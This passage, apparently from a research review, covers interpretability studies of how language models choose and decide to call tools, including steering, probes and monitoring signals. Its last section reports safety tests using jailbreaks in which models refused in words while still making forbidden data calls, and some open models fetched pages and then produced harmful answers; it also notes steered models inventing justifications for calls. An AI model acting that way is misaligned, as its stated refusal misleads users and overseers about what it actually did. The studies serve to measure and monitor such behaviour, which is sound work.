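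Wu and colleagues made the comparison at eight depths in each of three models. At each layer, they scaled every direction to the same length, 0.7 times the distance between the two tool vectors. The output direction in the table is the difference between the output weights for the first tokens of the two tool names. Each count is the number of switches among 210 held-out pairs on the renamed list.

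| Model and layer | Steering direction | Same, with its part along the output direction removed | Output direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 23 | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 28 | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
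| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 160 | 130 | 197 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, the output direction switches every pair, and the steering direction without its output part switches almost none. Between half and 70% of the way up, depending on the model, the latter switches more pairs than the former. At Gemma's layer 20, the steering direction makes about three times as many switches as the output direction, and removing its output part barely lowers that number. This lead is limited to a few layers, since the output direction makes more switches three layers later, and neither direction makes many four layers earlier (6 against 3).

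Removing a single output direction might leave traces of other tools' names, so they also removed the parts of the steering direction along all fifteen tools' output directions and restored its original length. On the original tool list, the stripped direction kept 92% to 100% of its switches at the layers where the steering direction had its largest lead. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched.

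The researchers had picked those layers using the same requests they used for scoring, which tends to inflate the result. When they fixed the layers and held out a different request, the steering direction still beat the target's own output direction in every case. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the steering direction made 83 and 87 switches, compared with 0 and 5 for the output direction.

The depth comparison shows that part of the preference for a tool is present, and affects the choice, well before the layers where the output weights can read it. This rules out the simplest deflationary explanation, that the steering vector is only the output weights for the tool's name. The middle layers could still be preparing the same name along another direction, which removing the final-layer version of the name would leave intact.

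### How the preference reaches the last token

To stay closer to the states a model reaches by itself, Wu and colleagues took two prompts of equal length that call for different tools and recorded the difference $\delta$ between their hidden states at the last token. They then patched the first prompt's run by adding all of $\delta$, only its component along the steering direction, or only the remainder. They measured how much of the gap between the two tools' first-token scores each patch closed.

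At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, patching in the whole difference closed 76% of the gap, the part along the steering direction 35%, the remainder 20%, and a random direction almost none. Across five models, the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 of the layers tested. At those layers, the steering part had between 30% and 84% of the whole patch's effect. Relative to its length, it always had more effect than the remainder, though at two layers by less than 10%. So the model's own states differ along the steering direction when it is about to call different tools, and that difference affects which tool it calls. The remainder also affects the choice at all 29 layers, so the steering direction accounts for only part of it.

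Before a certain layer, the hidden state at the last token has almost no effect on the model's choice of tool. Swapping in the entire hidden state in Qwen 3 4B closed 2% of the gap at layer 18 and 69% at layer 23. Yet in the base version of that model, the nearest tool vector at layer 18 identified the right tool for 51% of requests, compared with about 29% for guessing. The comparison is loose because the two measurements come from different versions of the model, but it suggests that an observer can read the information at a position before the model uses it there.

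The information has to arrive from other tokens through attention. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of single components. In the middle of the network, replacing one layer's attention output at the last prompt token closed 44% of the gap in Gemma 3 4B (layer 23) and 41% in Qwen 3 4B (layer 24). Replacing the feed-forward output at the same places closed 2% and 3%. At the first layer, replacing Gemma's feed-forward output had an effect at the request tokens. Qwen's first-layer patch closed 99% of the gap, but it amounts to replacing the whole request with the other one, so it doesn't show where the effect arises.

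The call decision seems to move from one token to another in a similar way. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports that patching is effective at the request's verb in earlier layers and at the last prompt token in later ones.

The evidence does not show that a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) choose the tool. In Gemma 3 4B, two heads in layer 17 had the largest individual effects, and the strongest head changed the original tool's score three times as much as the strongest feed-forward layer. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest feed-forward layer had about equal effects. Attention accounts for 80% to 88% of the summed effects, but Gemma has 272 heads to 34 feed-forward layers and Qwen has 1,152 to 36, and in both models the average feed-forward layer had a larger effect than the average head. Wu and colleagues do not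 claim to have found a complete circuit, and the difference between two models of the same size suggests that no single circuit would describe both.

In both models, the last feed-forward layer usually lowers the score of the tool that the model is about to name. This may only damp the model's confidence, as earlier work found late neurons that lower the score of the most likely token in general. If so, judging components by their contribution to the final score would wrongly suggest that this layer works against the choice.

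### Tools the direction cannot tell apart

Steering is hardest among similar tools. It never produced the target tool on a list of ten similar sports tools from ToolBench, a large collection of real programming interfaces (APIs). Wu and colleagues attribute this to such tools having nearly parallel vectors.

In a separate test of twelve pairs, with four trials for each, the edit never switched `send_email` to `send_message` in any of three models. That failure is ambiguous because both names start with "send", so the edit may have had no difference in the first token to act on. The pair `get_weather` and `fetch_weather`, whose names start differently but whose vectors are just as close to parallel (cosines of 0.97 to 0.997), switched in two of four trials.

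A larger test gave milder results. It used MetaTool, a benchmark in which each request comes with ten similar candidate tools, and the edit switched the choice in 64% to 68% of 995 requests. Similarity made switching harder but did not prevent it. The rate was 47% to 57% among the third of pairs with the most similar vectors, against 67% to 84% among the least similar third. Similar tools also cause selection errors without any edit. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) uses near-duplicates such as `get_current_weather` and `get_weather_forecast` to provoke errors in models that make almost none when the tools are distinct.

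The strongest evidence against a tool-level reading comes from a ToolBench list of five domains with three APIs each. Steering from one domain to another with a tool-specific direction moved the call to the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs, but to the right API in only 8 to 12. Wu and colleagues then built a direction from domain averages alone, without information about individual APIs. It reached the right API just as often, and in two of the three models it produced the same output as the tool-specific direction on all 30 pairs. The tool-specific direction never switched the call between two APIs in the same domain.

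On this list, the direction encodes the domain but not the specific API. This result may not generalise far, because the three APIs in each domain also share the first token of their names. An edit that acts on the first token could not have separated them even if the network represented each API distinctly.

Wu and colleagues also tested steering on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Its airline version has fourteen tools, eleven of them specific to airlines. In the 25 pairs where both tools were airline-specific, steering switched the full tool name in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B, compared with 70% and 60% in the full sample of 50 pairs. Some of these airline-specific names also begin the same way. The steering direction can therefore carry information about the individual tool even within one domain, at least when the names differ enough to show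 it.

### Does the hidden state hold a choice or a topic?

A request about the weather differs in subject from a request about a flight, and every tool vector on the main list contains that difference. The subject alone often identifies the tool. With the nearest-average rule, BGE-small, the sentence encoder given only the requests, picked the right tool for 81% of BFCL requests, more than the readout from any of the three instruction-tuned models. On MetaTool the encoder reached 75%, and only Llama's hidden state did better, by two points.

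Accuracy on the right tool is a poor test of a decision because it measures what the request calls for. Separating the decision from the request requires cases where the model does something else. Wu and colleagues created such cases by deleting the requested tool from the list and leaving the request unchanged. In 35 of 45 runs across three models, the model named another tool from the list. They then compared how well the hidden states before and after the deletion predicted the replacement.

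At the last layer, the state after the deletion predicted 22 of the 35 replacements, compared with 7 for the state before the deletion. In the middle layers, the state after predicted 16 and the state before predicted 8. Chance was 1 in 14. The request was the same before and after, so a sentence encoder that sees only the request would give the same answer both times. The hidden state therefore responds to the available tools. The experiment is small, and more than half of the middle-layer predictions were wrong, but it is better evidence of a choice than any of the accuracies on BFCL.

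In the airline benchmark, the broad topic is constant. Wu and colleagues recorded hidden states from multi-turn conversations just before the model wrote a tool's name, and trained a probe to predict which tool followed. For each model, they kept only the tools it had called at least ten times, which left between five and nine. Across five models, the probe's accuracy ranged from 61% in Gemma 3 4B to 89% in Qwen 3 14B. In every model, this was at least 32 percentage points better than always guessing the most frequent tool.

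They also checked whether the probe was reading the name the model was about to write. They replaced the fourteen names with `act_A` to `act_N`, in the tool list and in the conversation so far, then made a second version that gave every tool a different letter. A probe trained on one version did as well on the other as on its own, with accuracies from 57% to 89%. If it had been recognising the upcoming letter, it should have failed on the other version. The steering results lack this kind of evidence, because steering switched at most 2 of 210 pairs under anonymous labels such as `tool_00`, which share their first token.

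Still, the airline test rules out only the broad topic as an explanation. A customer who wants to cancel a booking and one who wants to add a suitcase are both talking about flights, but anyone who reads the conversation could guess the next tool fairly often. The controls in this test were shuffled labels, random features and the most frequent tool, none of which uses the conversation. A text classifier given the whole conversation would have been the right baseline, for the same reason that the sentence encoder was on BFCL.

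Two further findings count against relying on the readout alone. When Wu and colleagues built the vectors from ambiguous requests such as "Put something on", the readout in Gemma 3 4B was still right for 26 of 30 requests, but successful switches fell from 28 to 12. The readout stayed accurate even though the vectors lost much of their causal effect. In twenty airline tasks, they also replaced the model's call whenever the nearest tool vector was for a different tool. Task success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models. With so few tasks, none of these changes is statistically clear, but they don't suggest that the readout chooses tools better than the model does.

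### From tools to capabilities

A tool vector is at most a code for one tool. It still works fairly well when the rest of the list changes. After five tools were removed or added, the old vectors still switched 18 to 20 of 20 pairs in the two 4B models and 11 of 20 in Llama, about as well as freshly computed ones. But an observer needs a new vector for every new tool, built from example requests. The vectors can also help flag likely errors, but that use has the same difficulty. A more general code would have to represent something common to many tools, such as the difference between looking something up and changing it.

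Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, looked for codes of this kind. They classify each request by three yes-or-no properties. Source is whether the request needs outside information, such as a footballer's current club, or can be answered from the request itself or the model's memory. Transformation is whether the task needs processing, such as calculation or comparison. World Effect is whether the request asks for a change, such as a booking or a payment, or only for information. Together, the properties define eight classes. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest has all three properties.

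They trained one linear probe per property on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, depending on which of four models was tested. The best of three text-only classifiers got 86%. Of the test requests, 400 came from five domains, such as healthcare appointments and government services, that were absent from the matching part of the training data. Each scenario also appeared in all eight versions, so the class could not be inferred from the domain.

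The probes' lead over the text classifiers grew on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but also supplies the number it asks about. Accuracy on all three properties fell to between 58% and 62% for the probes and to between 36% and 39% for the text classifiers. Accuracy held up best on World Effect. On the misleading requests aimed at that property, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time and the best text classifier 79%.

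The "silent" in the title refers to a second comparison. When Choo and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests in words, with four worked examples in the prompt, the models got all three properties right for only 54% to 69% of requests. The comparison was uneven, because the probes had learned the labels from 1,600 examples. In Llama, the written answers were nearly as accurate as the probe on World Effect (98% against 99%). Most of the gap between them comes from Source, where the boundary between what a model knows and what it must look up is partly a matter of convention.

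Such a code may not be a decision, because the labels describe the request by construction. Choo and colleagues chose properties that a reader can infer from the text alone, and for World Effect they went by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as asking for information even if the user means to book one. The study did not cover tool availability or execution, so there was no choice of tool for the probes to read. Much of the information is also present after the first of Llama's 32 layers, where the three probes were already right for 87% to 93% of validation requests, compared with 50% for guessing.

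A description could still feed into a decision. A model that represents "this request changes something" in the same way for hotels, invoices and calendars could use that code to favour booking over searching in all three. Choo and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, and they say that causal use in tool selection remains untested. An experiment could give an agent both a search tool and a booking tool, take a request to look up a flight, and replace its World Effect value with the one from a request to reserve a hotel room. If the agent then booked the flight, and the same direction worked for payments and appointments, the code would be functioning as a shared decision.

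Deleting a tool, as Wu and colleagues did, can test without steering whether the hidden state encodes a description of the request or a choice of tool. If the booking tool is removed from the list, the request is still for a booking, so a description should stay the same, but a choice of tool has to change.

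## Deciding whether to call a tool at all

The models in Wu and colleagues' main tests had to call a tool. Ordinarily a model can also answer from memory, ask for missing details or explain that none of its tools fits. The choice of whether to call a tool is a more promising candidate for a shared decision variable than the choice of which tool to call, because its two outcomes are the same for every tool. Several groups have read this choice from hidden states and changed it by steering, but few checked whether the signal carries over to a tool that wasn't used to find it.

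### Reading the call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two models that write a chain of thought before they act, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice test examples, each with a request, a list of tools (sometimes empty) and a label for the right action. The right action is a tool call in about 57% of them. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that its tools can't do the job. Their second benchmark combines two parts of BFCL, one with simple requests that a listed tool can handle and one with requests that no listed tool fits.

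They let each model reason and act and labelled each example by whether the model called a tool. They then trained a separate logistic probe at each of nine positions in each sampled layer, from the last token of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning. Before the first reasoning token, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.9 in the fourth. The dip in accuracy came about 5% of the way into the reasoning.

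A late probe may succeed just because the model is about to write the call marker. Probing a reasoning model at the end of the prompt avoids this problem, because the next token belongs to the chain of thought whether or not a call follows later.

The probe may be succeeding by using information that is already in the prompt. The two kinds of example in the BFCL set differ mainly in whether any listed tool suits the request, which anyone can see by reading the prompt. A hidden state that encoded only whether a tool fits would predict a competent model's behaviour very well. Suppose half the requests call for a tool and the model does the sensible thing on 95% of each half. A probe that recognised only the sensible action, with no information about the model's own choice, would have an AUROC of 0.95. The two kinds of example also come from different parts of BFCL, so differences in phrasing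 could help the probe too.

Esakkiraja and colleagues compared probes across layers and positions, but not with a classifier given only the text. The informative examples would be those where the model calls a tool that doesn't fit the prompt or ignores one that does.

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found similar early signals for answers to questions. They trained linear probes on instruction-tuned models at the last token before the chain of thought and predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. A question's wording may favour one answer, but it doesn't reveal the answer as directly as an empty tool list reveals that there is no tool to call. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers, significantly more than steering along orthogonal directions. So models can lean towards an outcome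 before they reason about it, even without a tool list.

### Pushing the decision

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the difference of means at the last prompt token between examples that led to a tool call and examples that did not. They added a multiple of this difference on 100 held-out examples where the model had not called a tool, and subtracted it on 100 where it had. The table shows how often the action flipped at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

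| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-4B flipped its decision less often, in 18% to 29% of examples. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction from an unrelated task, one that separates "true" from "false" answers to logic problems. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, so changing a call depends on the direction used, not just on disturbing the model.

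For GLM on When2Call, the decision was much easier to read than to change. The probe read it well, but pushing hard along the difference of means suppressed only one call in nine.

The researchers took the vector from the model's state before it reasoned, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The vector was therefore still acting when the model finished reasoning and either wrote the call marker or didn't. The flips show that the direction influences calls, but not that the early state does. A cleaner test of an early decision would add the vector only at the last prompt token, then let the model reason without further intervention.

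The steering was also strong. By the paper's formula, the largest settings add 12 times the difference between the two averages, or 30 times for GLM on BFCL, whereas Wu and colleagues added 0.7 times the difference between two tool vectors. Unless the researchers scaled the vector down first, steering this strong puts the model in states far outside any it reaches by itself.

In one example, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool is `set_volume`. The probe estimated a 0.16 probability of a call, and Qwen3-4B did not call the tool, but replied that it could not play songs. Under steering, it again wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and made that call.

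So the steering changed the model's argument as well as adding a call, and this was typical. Two language models judged the steered responses against the unsteered ones, and they agreed on the category for 58 of the induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered model had invented something to justify the call, such as a default value or a wish the user had not expressed. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Cox and colleagues saw related failures when their steering produced wrong answers. Some chains of thought contained false premises, and others drew conclusions that did not follow from true premises.

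Steering to suppress tool calls tended to introduce doubt into the model's reasoning. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered Qwen3-4B called the search tool after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, it questioned whether the tool also needed the name of the state, and asked the user for it. Even in the When2Call examples where Qwen3-4B still called the tool under steering, its average chain of thought grew from 208 to 477 tokens.

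Another example hints that the direction carries more than a signal for calling. A user asked for an application's name and version, which none of the four listed tools could supply. When steered towards a call, Qwen3-4B began by writing that it needed `get_current_weather`, which was not on the list. It then went through the listed tools and declined to call any, as it had without steering. A general push towards calling would not explain the mention of weather, so the averages may have kept some trace of particular tools. One example can't establish that, but a test on new tools would expose such a trace.

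Esakkiraja and colleagues report no results for tools left out of the training data. The tool list varied from one example to the next, so their probes could not have relied on recognising a single tool. But they divided the examples at random, so the same tool could appear in both training and test data.

### Needing a tool and calling one

A probe for need predicts whether the model could manage without the tool, not whether the model will call it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* defines need by each model's own success. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and a tool counted as necessary if the model failed even once. The researchers then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call.

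The experiments tested two Qwen and two Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Depending on the model, it either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of arithmetic problems and missed a needed call on only 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B missed a needed call on 39.0%.

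These figures depend partly on how the researchers defined needing a tool. A problem that a model gets right nine times out of ten counts as needing one, and more attempts give the model more chances to fail. Increasing the attempts per problem from five to fifteen raised the share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool from 26% to 35%, on average across the four models.

The researchers trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict whether a tool was needed and the other to predict whether the model would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The call probe scored at least 0.4 across most layers and positions in nearly every model. The need probe reached that score at many layers and positions on arithmetic but at far fewer on TruthfulQA. The two probes' directions were nearly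 perpendicular at the last token in the late layers, including in a model with 70 billion parameters, where the cosines at the final layer were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

The researchers offer this geometry as an explanation of the mismatch, but the geometry may only be another description of it. The correlation between needing a tool and calling one, calculated from their published counts, ranges from −0.07 to 0.23 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on almost unrelated labels will tend to find almost unrelated directions, whatever the network does with the information. The partial alignment in some intermediate places is more surprising.

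### Does the model know that it needs the tool?

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" implies a stronger claim. The researchers treated the need probe's prediction as what the model believes. For each request to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the actual need for a tool, the probe's prediction and the model's action. In most of the errors, the probe was right about need but the model did not act accordingly. They conclude that the models usually recognise when they need a tool and fail to act on it. The abstract of *ASA* similarly reports that need can be decoded almost perfectly from a model's middle layers, even though the model remains reluctant to call a tool.

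The researchers trained the probe on the model's actual success and failure, so a good probe agrees with actual need by design, and nearly all of the mismatch has to appear between the probe and the action. A rule that counts the digits in each arithmetic problem could produce the same result. If the model fails on the long problems, the rule would predict need well, and the same analysis would again place most of the errors between recognition and action, even though the digit count is not a belief of the model's.

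The need probe may be doing something similar with the hidden state. Its results fit that explanation. It did best on arithmetic, where, as the researchers point out, a problem's difficulty is visible in its text. It was much weaker on factual questions, where the wording gives little indication of difficulty.

When the researchers asked the models whether they needed a tool, yes or no, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need on arithmetic problems (0.07 to 0.23). Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. The models mostly acted in line with their answers, and in three of the four, the answer and the action differed on only 2% to 5% of the arithmetic problems.

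If belief means what a model states and acts on, the probe is the measure that disagrees with the others. The researchers reply that a model that has just written "no" tends to stay consistent with that answer, and that asking the question changes the model's behaviour. Asking changed whether Qwen3-8B made a call on nearly half of the arithmetic problems. These are fair reasons to distrust the answers as a measure of belief, but they don't make the probe a better measure.

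The researchers also used the probe to control the model, forcing it to open a tool call when the probe predicted that one was needed and blocking the call marker otherwise. This reduced misaligned tool use by 35% to 77%. Because the action follows the probe, the remaining misalignment is the probe's own error rate. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the misalignment from a crude policy of never calling a tool, calculated from the share of questions that needed one in the full datasets. The other two columns come from held-out questions.

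| Model and dataset | Misaligned before | With the probe in control | If the model never called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The 77% reduction was for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and removing the calculator would have achieved most of it. The probe is more useful in the other three cases, especially for Llama on arithmetic. The hidden state clearly holds usable information about whether the model is likely to fail.

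For that information to be part of a decision, it has to influence the call. The evidence doesn't show whether it does, because the researchers steered only along the call direction. With the steering strength tuned to correct misaligned cases, this corrected 94.5% to 100% of those in arithmetic and 66% to 99% of those in TruthfulQA. They didn't steer along the need direction because, they reasoned, no output displays a model's belief. But the call itself is an output. Steering along the need direction in an earlier layer and counting the calls would show whether need influences calling. If the count didn't change, that would be much better support for a gap than the angle between two probes.

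### The need signal in eighteen environments

Sun and colleagues tested the need signal on more varied tasks. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has eighteen simulated environments, each with its own tools. A model may need these tools because it lacks the computing power, knowledge or reliability to solve a task alone. In the environment for hash functions (procedures that turn a text into a fixed code), an easy task is to give a standard hash of "hello", which a model may have memorised, while a hard one uses an algorithm the researchers made up. Across all the environments, six models working without tools solved on average 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

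Their need probe could also be detecting difficulty, though they did more to check. Among medium tasks alone, its AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.91, so it doesn't merely separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each difficulty level mixes fifteen kinds of single-step task, and recognising the kind may help a lot in predicting success.

They also trained a difficulty probe on only the easy and hard labels. In one comparison at similar numbers of calls, Qwen3-4B reached 84.8% accuracy with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. The need probe had more training examples, including all the medium ones, which could account for some of its small lead. Sun and colleagues say the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues.

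A method called Probe&Prefill uses this signal. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the software then begins the model's reply with a sentence stating either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues from this sentence but may still do the opposite. Across the six models, the method reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The accuracy loss was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, at almost ten points, and that model often did not follow the opening sentence.

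One comparison in this work is stronger evidence than the cosines that needing a tool is distinct from calling one. Sun and colleagues kept the method the same but replaced the need probe in Qwen3-4B with other signals, including the probability that the first token is a call marker, which measures the model's own tendency to call. At about 0.76 calls per task in each case, accuracy was 90.4% with the need probe and 85.6% with the tendency to call. The need probe must therefore carry information that the tendency to call lacks. Asking the model whether it could manage alone provided some of that information, since using its yes-or-no answers gave 87.1% accuracy.

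Some of the transfer tests come close to a test on new tools. Within each category, the researchers trained a probe on three of the five single-step environments and got nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and number of calls as with a probe trained on all five. But they scored it on all five, including the three it was trained on, so the result is weaker evidence about the two new ones. They also applied a When2Tool probe, without retraining it, to six question-answering benchmarks with a search tool. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.80, well below its score on When2Tool but in most cases close to that of a probe trained on the benchmark itself. The signal that a tool is needed is at least partly general, but these tests don't show that a common signal triggers the calls.

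### A call direction tried on six new tools

That takes a direction built from calls to some tools and an intervention on others. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, did this with a search tool, a calculator and a Python interpreter. They gave a model all three tools and scored each question $q$ by the log-probability that its first token would be the call marker:

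$$s(q)=\log P(\text{call marker}\mid q)$$

They then averaged the activations at the last prompt token for the questions with the highest scores and for those with the lowest, and took the difference between the two means, $v$. Because the high-scoring questions were a nearly even mix of factual, arithmetic and coding ones, $v$ should not favour any one tool. They added $\alpha v$ at one layer, at every token position, while the model ran.

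Steering worked in both directions in five models, each with its own vector. At $\alpha=-2$, the models stopped calling tools altogether. At $\alpha=+2$, four of them called a tool on every question, and Qwen3-4B's call rate rose from 7% to 82%. The five included gpt-oss-20b, which Esakkiraja and colleagues had left out of their steering because they thought its architecture would need a different technique. Steering had little effect on which tool Qwen3-4B picked. At $\alpha=+2$, all its calls on factual questions still went to the search tool, and 99% of its calls on arithmetic questions went to the calculator.

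Chen and colleagues tested six new tools, offering the model one at a time with 100 requests suited to that tool. They subtracted the direction built from the original three tools and measured how far the log-probability of the call marker fell. For comparison, they did the same with a direction built from requests for the new tool, scaled to the same length.

| New tool | Drop with the three-tool direction | Drop with the tool's own direction |
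|---|---|---|
| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| Email | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| Database query | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Share price | 23.9 | 16.6 |

The drops are in natural-log units, so even the smallest in the middle column means the probability of a call fell by a factor of more than 500 million. Subtracting the direction suppressed calls to all six tools, as expected if the tools share a signal. In the toy network with a separate axis for each tool, a direction built from three tools would have no component along a fourth tool's axis, so subtracting it would leave calls to that tool unchanged.

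The three-tool direction beat the tool's own direction in five cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues built each tool's own direction by contrasting requests for that tool with questions from the main pool. A weather request and a trivia question differ in topic as well as in whether a weather call follows, so part of that direction's length probably reflects topic. The comparison also covers only suppression, so it doesn't show whether adding the direction would start calls to the new tools. For those tools, the table gives changes in probability, not the number of calls the model made.

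A more basic worry is that the direction may act only on the call marker, which is the same for all nine tools. Chen and colleagues ranked the questions by the probability of that marker and also judged success by it.

The effect of depth counts against the simplest version of this worry. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, steering below layer 7 had little effect, and control was strongest and most regular at layers 21 to 24. Control became erratic in later layers, and at layer 27 doubling the strength of suppression undid much of its effect. Chen and colleagues infer that the decision forms in the middle-to-late layers and that later interventions act increasingly on the output. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that the output direction was still the weaker one at layer 24 in a Qwen model of the same size. But their tests concerned tool names, and Chen and colleagues' result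 still needs the same comparison with an output direction for the call marker.

Other evidence also suggests that the vector does more than raise a token's score. Chen and colleagues sorted factual questions by how often people look up their subjects on Wikipedia, a rough guide to what a model is likely to know. Without steering, the model's initial tendency to call a tool was almost the same for obscure and famous subjects. When they added the vector equally to all the questions, most of the new calls were for obscure subjects. If the vector only raised the marker token's score by a uniform amount, calls should have increased about equally for both groups, because their initial tendencies were so similar. Information about whether a tool is needed therefore seems to affect calling somewhere after the vector is added, or later in the answer, which fits poorly with the idea that the two signals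 never interact.

The direction still falls short of a decision variable in at least one model, Qwen3-4B, where moving the hidden state along it within the normal range has only a modest effect on tool calls. Besides adding the vector, Chen and colleagues fixed the hidden state's projection on it at the same value for every question. Raising this value from two standard deviations below the usual average to two above increased the call rate from 1% to 100% in the multimodal model Gemma-4-E4B, but only from 1% to 11% in Qwen. At three standard deviations above the average, Qwen's call rate was 16%.

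Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping works less well in Qwen because it erases the differences between questions, which addition preserves. The size of the change may also matter, since adding the vector at $\alpha=+2$ may move the state more than three standard deviations, to values the model never reaches by itself.

Ablating the direction raised the call rate from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma. The projection is normally negative in both models, so setting it to zero pushes the model towards calling. The new rates are close to what the clamping results predict.

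*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, from the same group, also raised and lowered tool use by steering, in five models and three domains. But the directions had an irregular geometry, which makes it harder to say that the network stores a single call signal. Both findings can be true if calls to different tools share a component and also have components of their own, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret their results on the six new tools. A shared component would be enough for a monitor, provided it is more than the marker.

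Chen and colleagues also note that, in models that reason first, they could read the decision only after skipping the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read it before the reasoning began because they used a different measure. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the first token is a call marker, which is uninformative when that token opens a chain of thought. A probe trained on the eventual action, as Esakkiraja and colleagues used, can still find a signal at that point. None of these experiments tested whether this earlier signal, which would be the most useful for monitoring, transfers to a new tool.

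## Refusing in words while making the call

A model can refuse a harmful request in writing, by not making the tool call, or both. If one decision controlled both the text and the tool calls, a model that refused in writing would not make the call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which a model refused in writing but still made a forbidden call.

Six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were tested with simulated tools in six regulated fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Most requests were for data the model should not fetch, and some used known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). The system prompt was neutral, contained a safety reminder, or encouraged tool use. Of the 17,420 runs, 3,887 used legitimate requests as controls. Fixed rules determined whether a call was forbidden, and a search for typical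 phrases determined whether the final reply was a refusal.

All six models sometimes refused in words while making a forbidden call. Five did so in fewer than 10% of runs under every prompt, but GPT-5.2 did so in 21% of runs under the neutral prompt and 28% under the encouraging one. With the safety reminder, 219 cases remained across the six models. A model that rarely refuses scores low on this measure, so the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. That share ranged from 1% for Claude with the safety reminder to 79% (211 of 266 refusals) for GPT-5.2 with the encouraging prompt.

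Claude's rates are low partly because it rarely used the tools, making no call in 74% of neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But in four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so using the tools almost always meant breaking the rules.

The scoring also leaves the order of events unclear, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged the reply that a model wrote after all its calls. A model that fetches a file, reads it and then declines to pass it on counts as a mismatch, even though it may have made one decision before reading the file and another afterwards.

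Nawal and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only refusals in the same turn as the call, before the tool had returned anything. The seven open models they tested, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, wrote such a refusal with 33.6% of their calls on harmful requests. The rate ranged from 0% for Mistral 7B, which made few calls, to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo.

Each request asks the model to open a web page and then do something harmful with it, so some models may have opened the page and refused only the harmful part, but this can't explain all the cases. In Mistral Nemo, 46.6% of calls came with a refusal, and 86.8% ended in an answer that a judge model rated harmful. Those percentages add up to more than 100, so in at least a third of its calls the model refused, fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer. In these cases the model's later text was harmful too, which is hard to reconcile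 with the idea that a model is safe in what it writes and unsafe only in how it uses tools.

### The same request with and without tools

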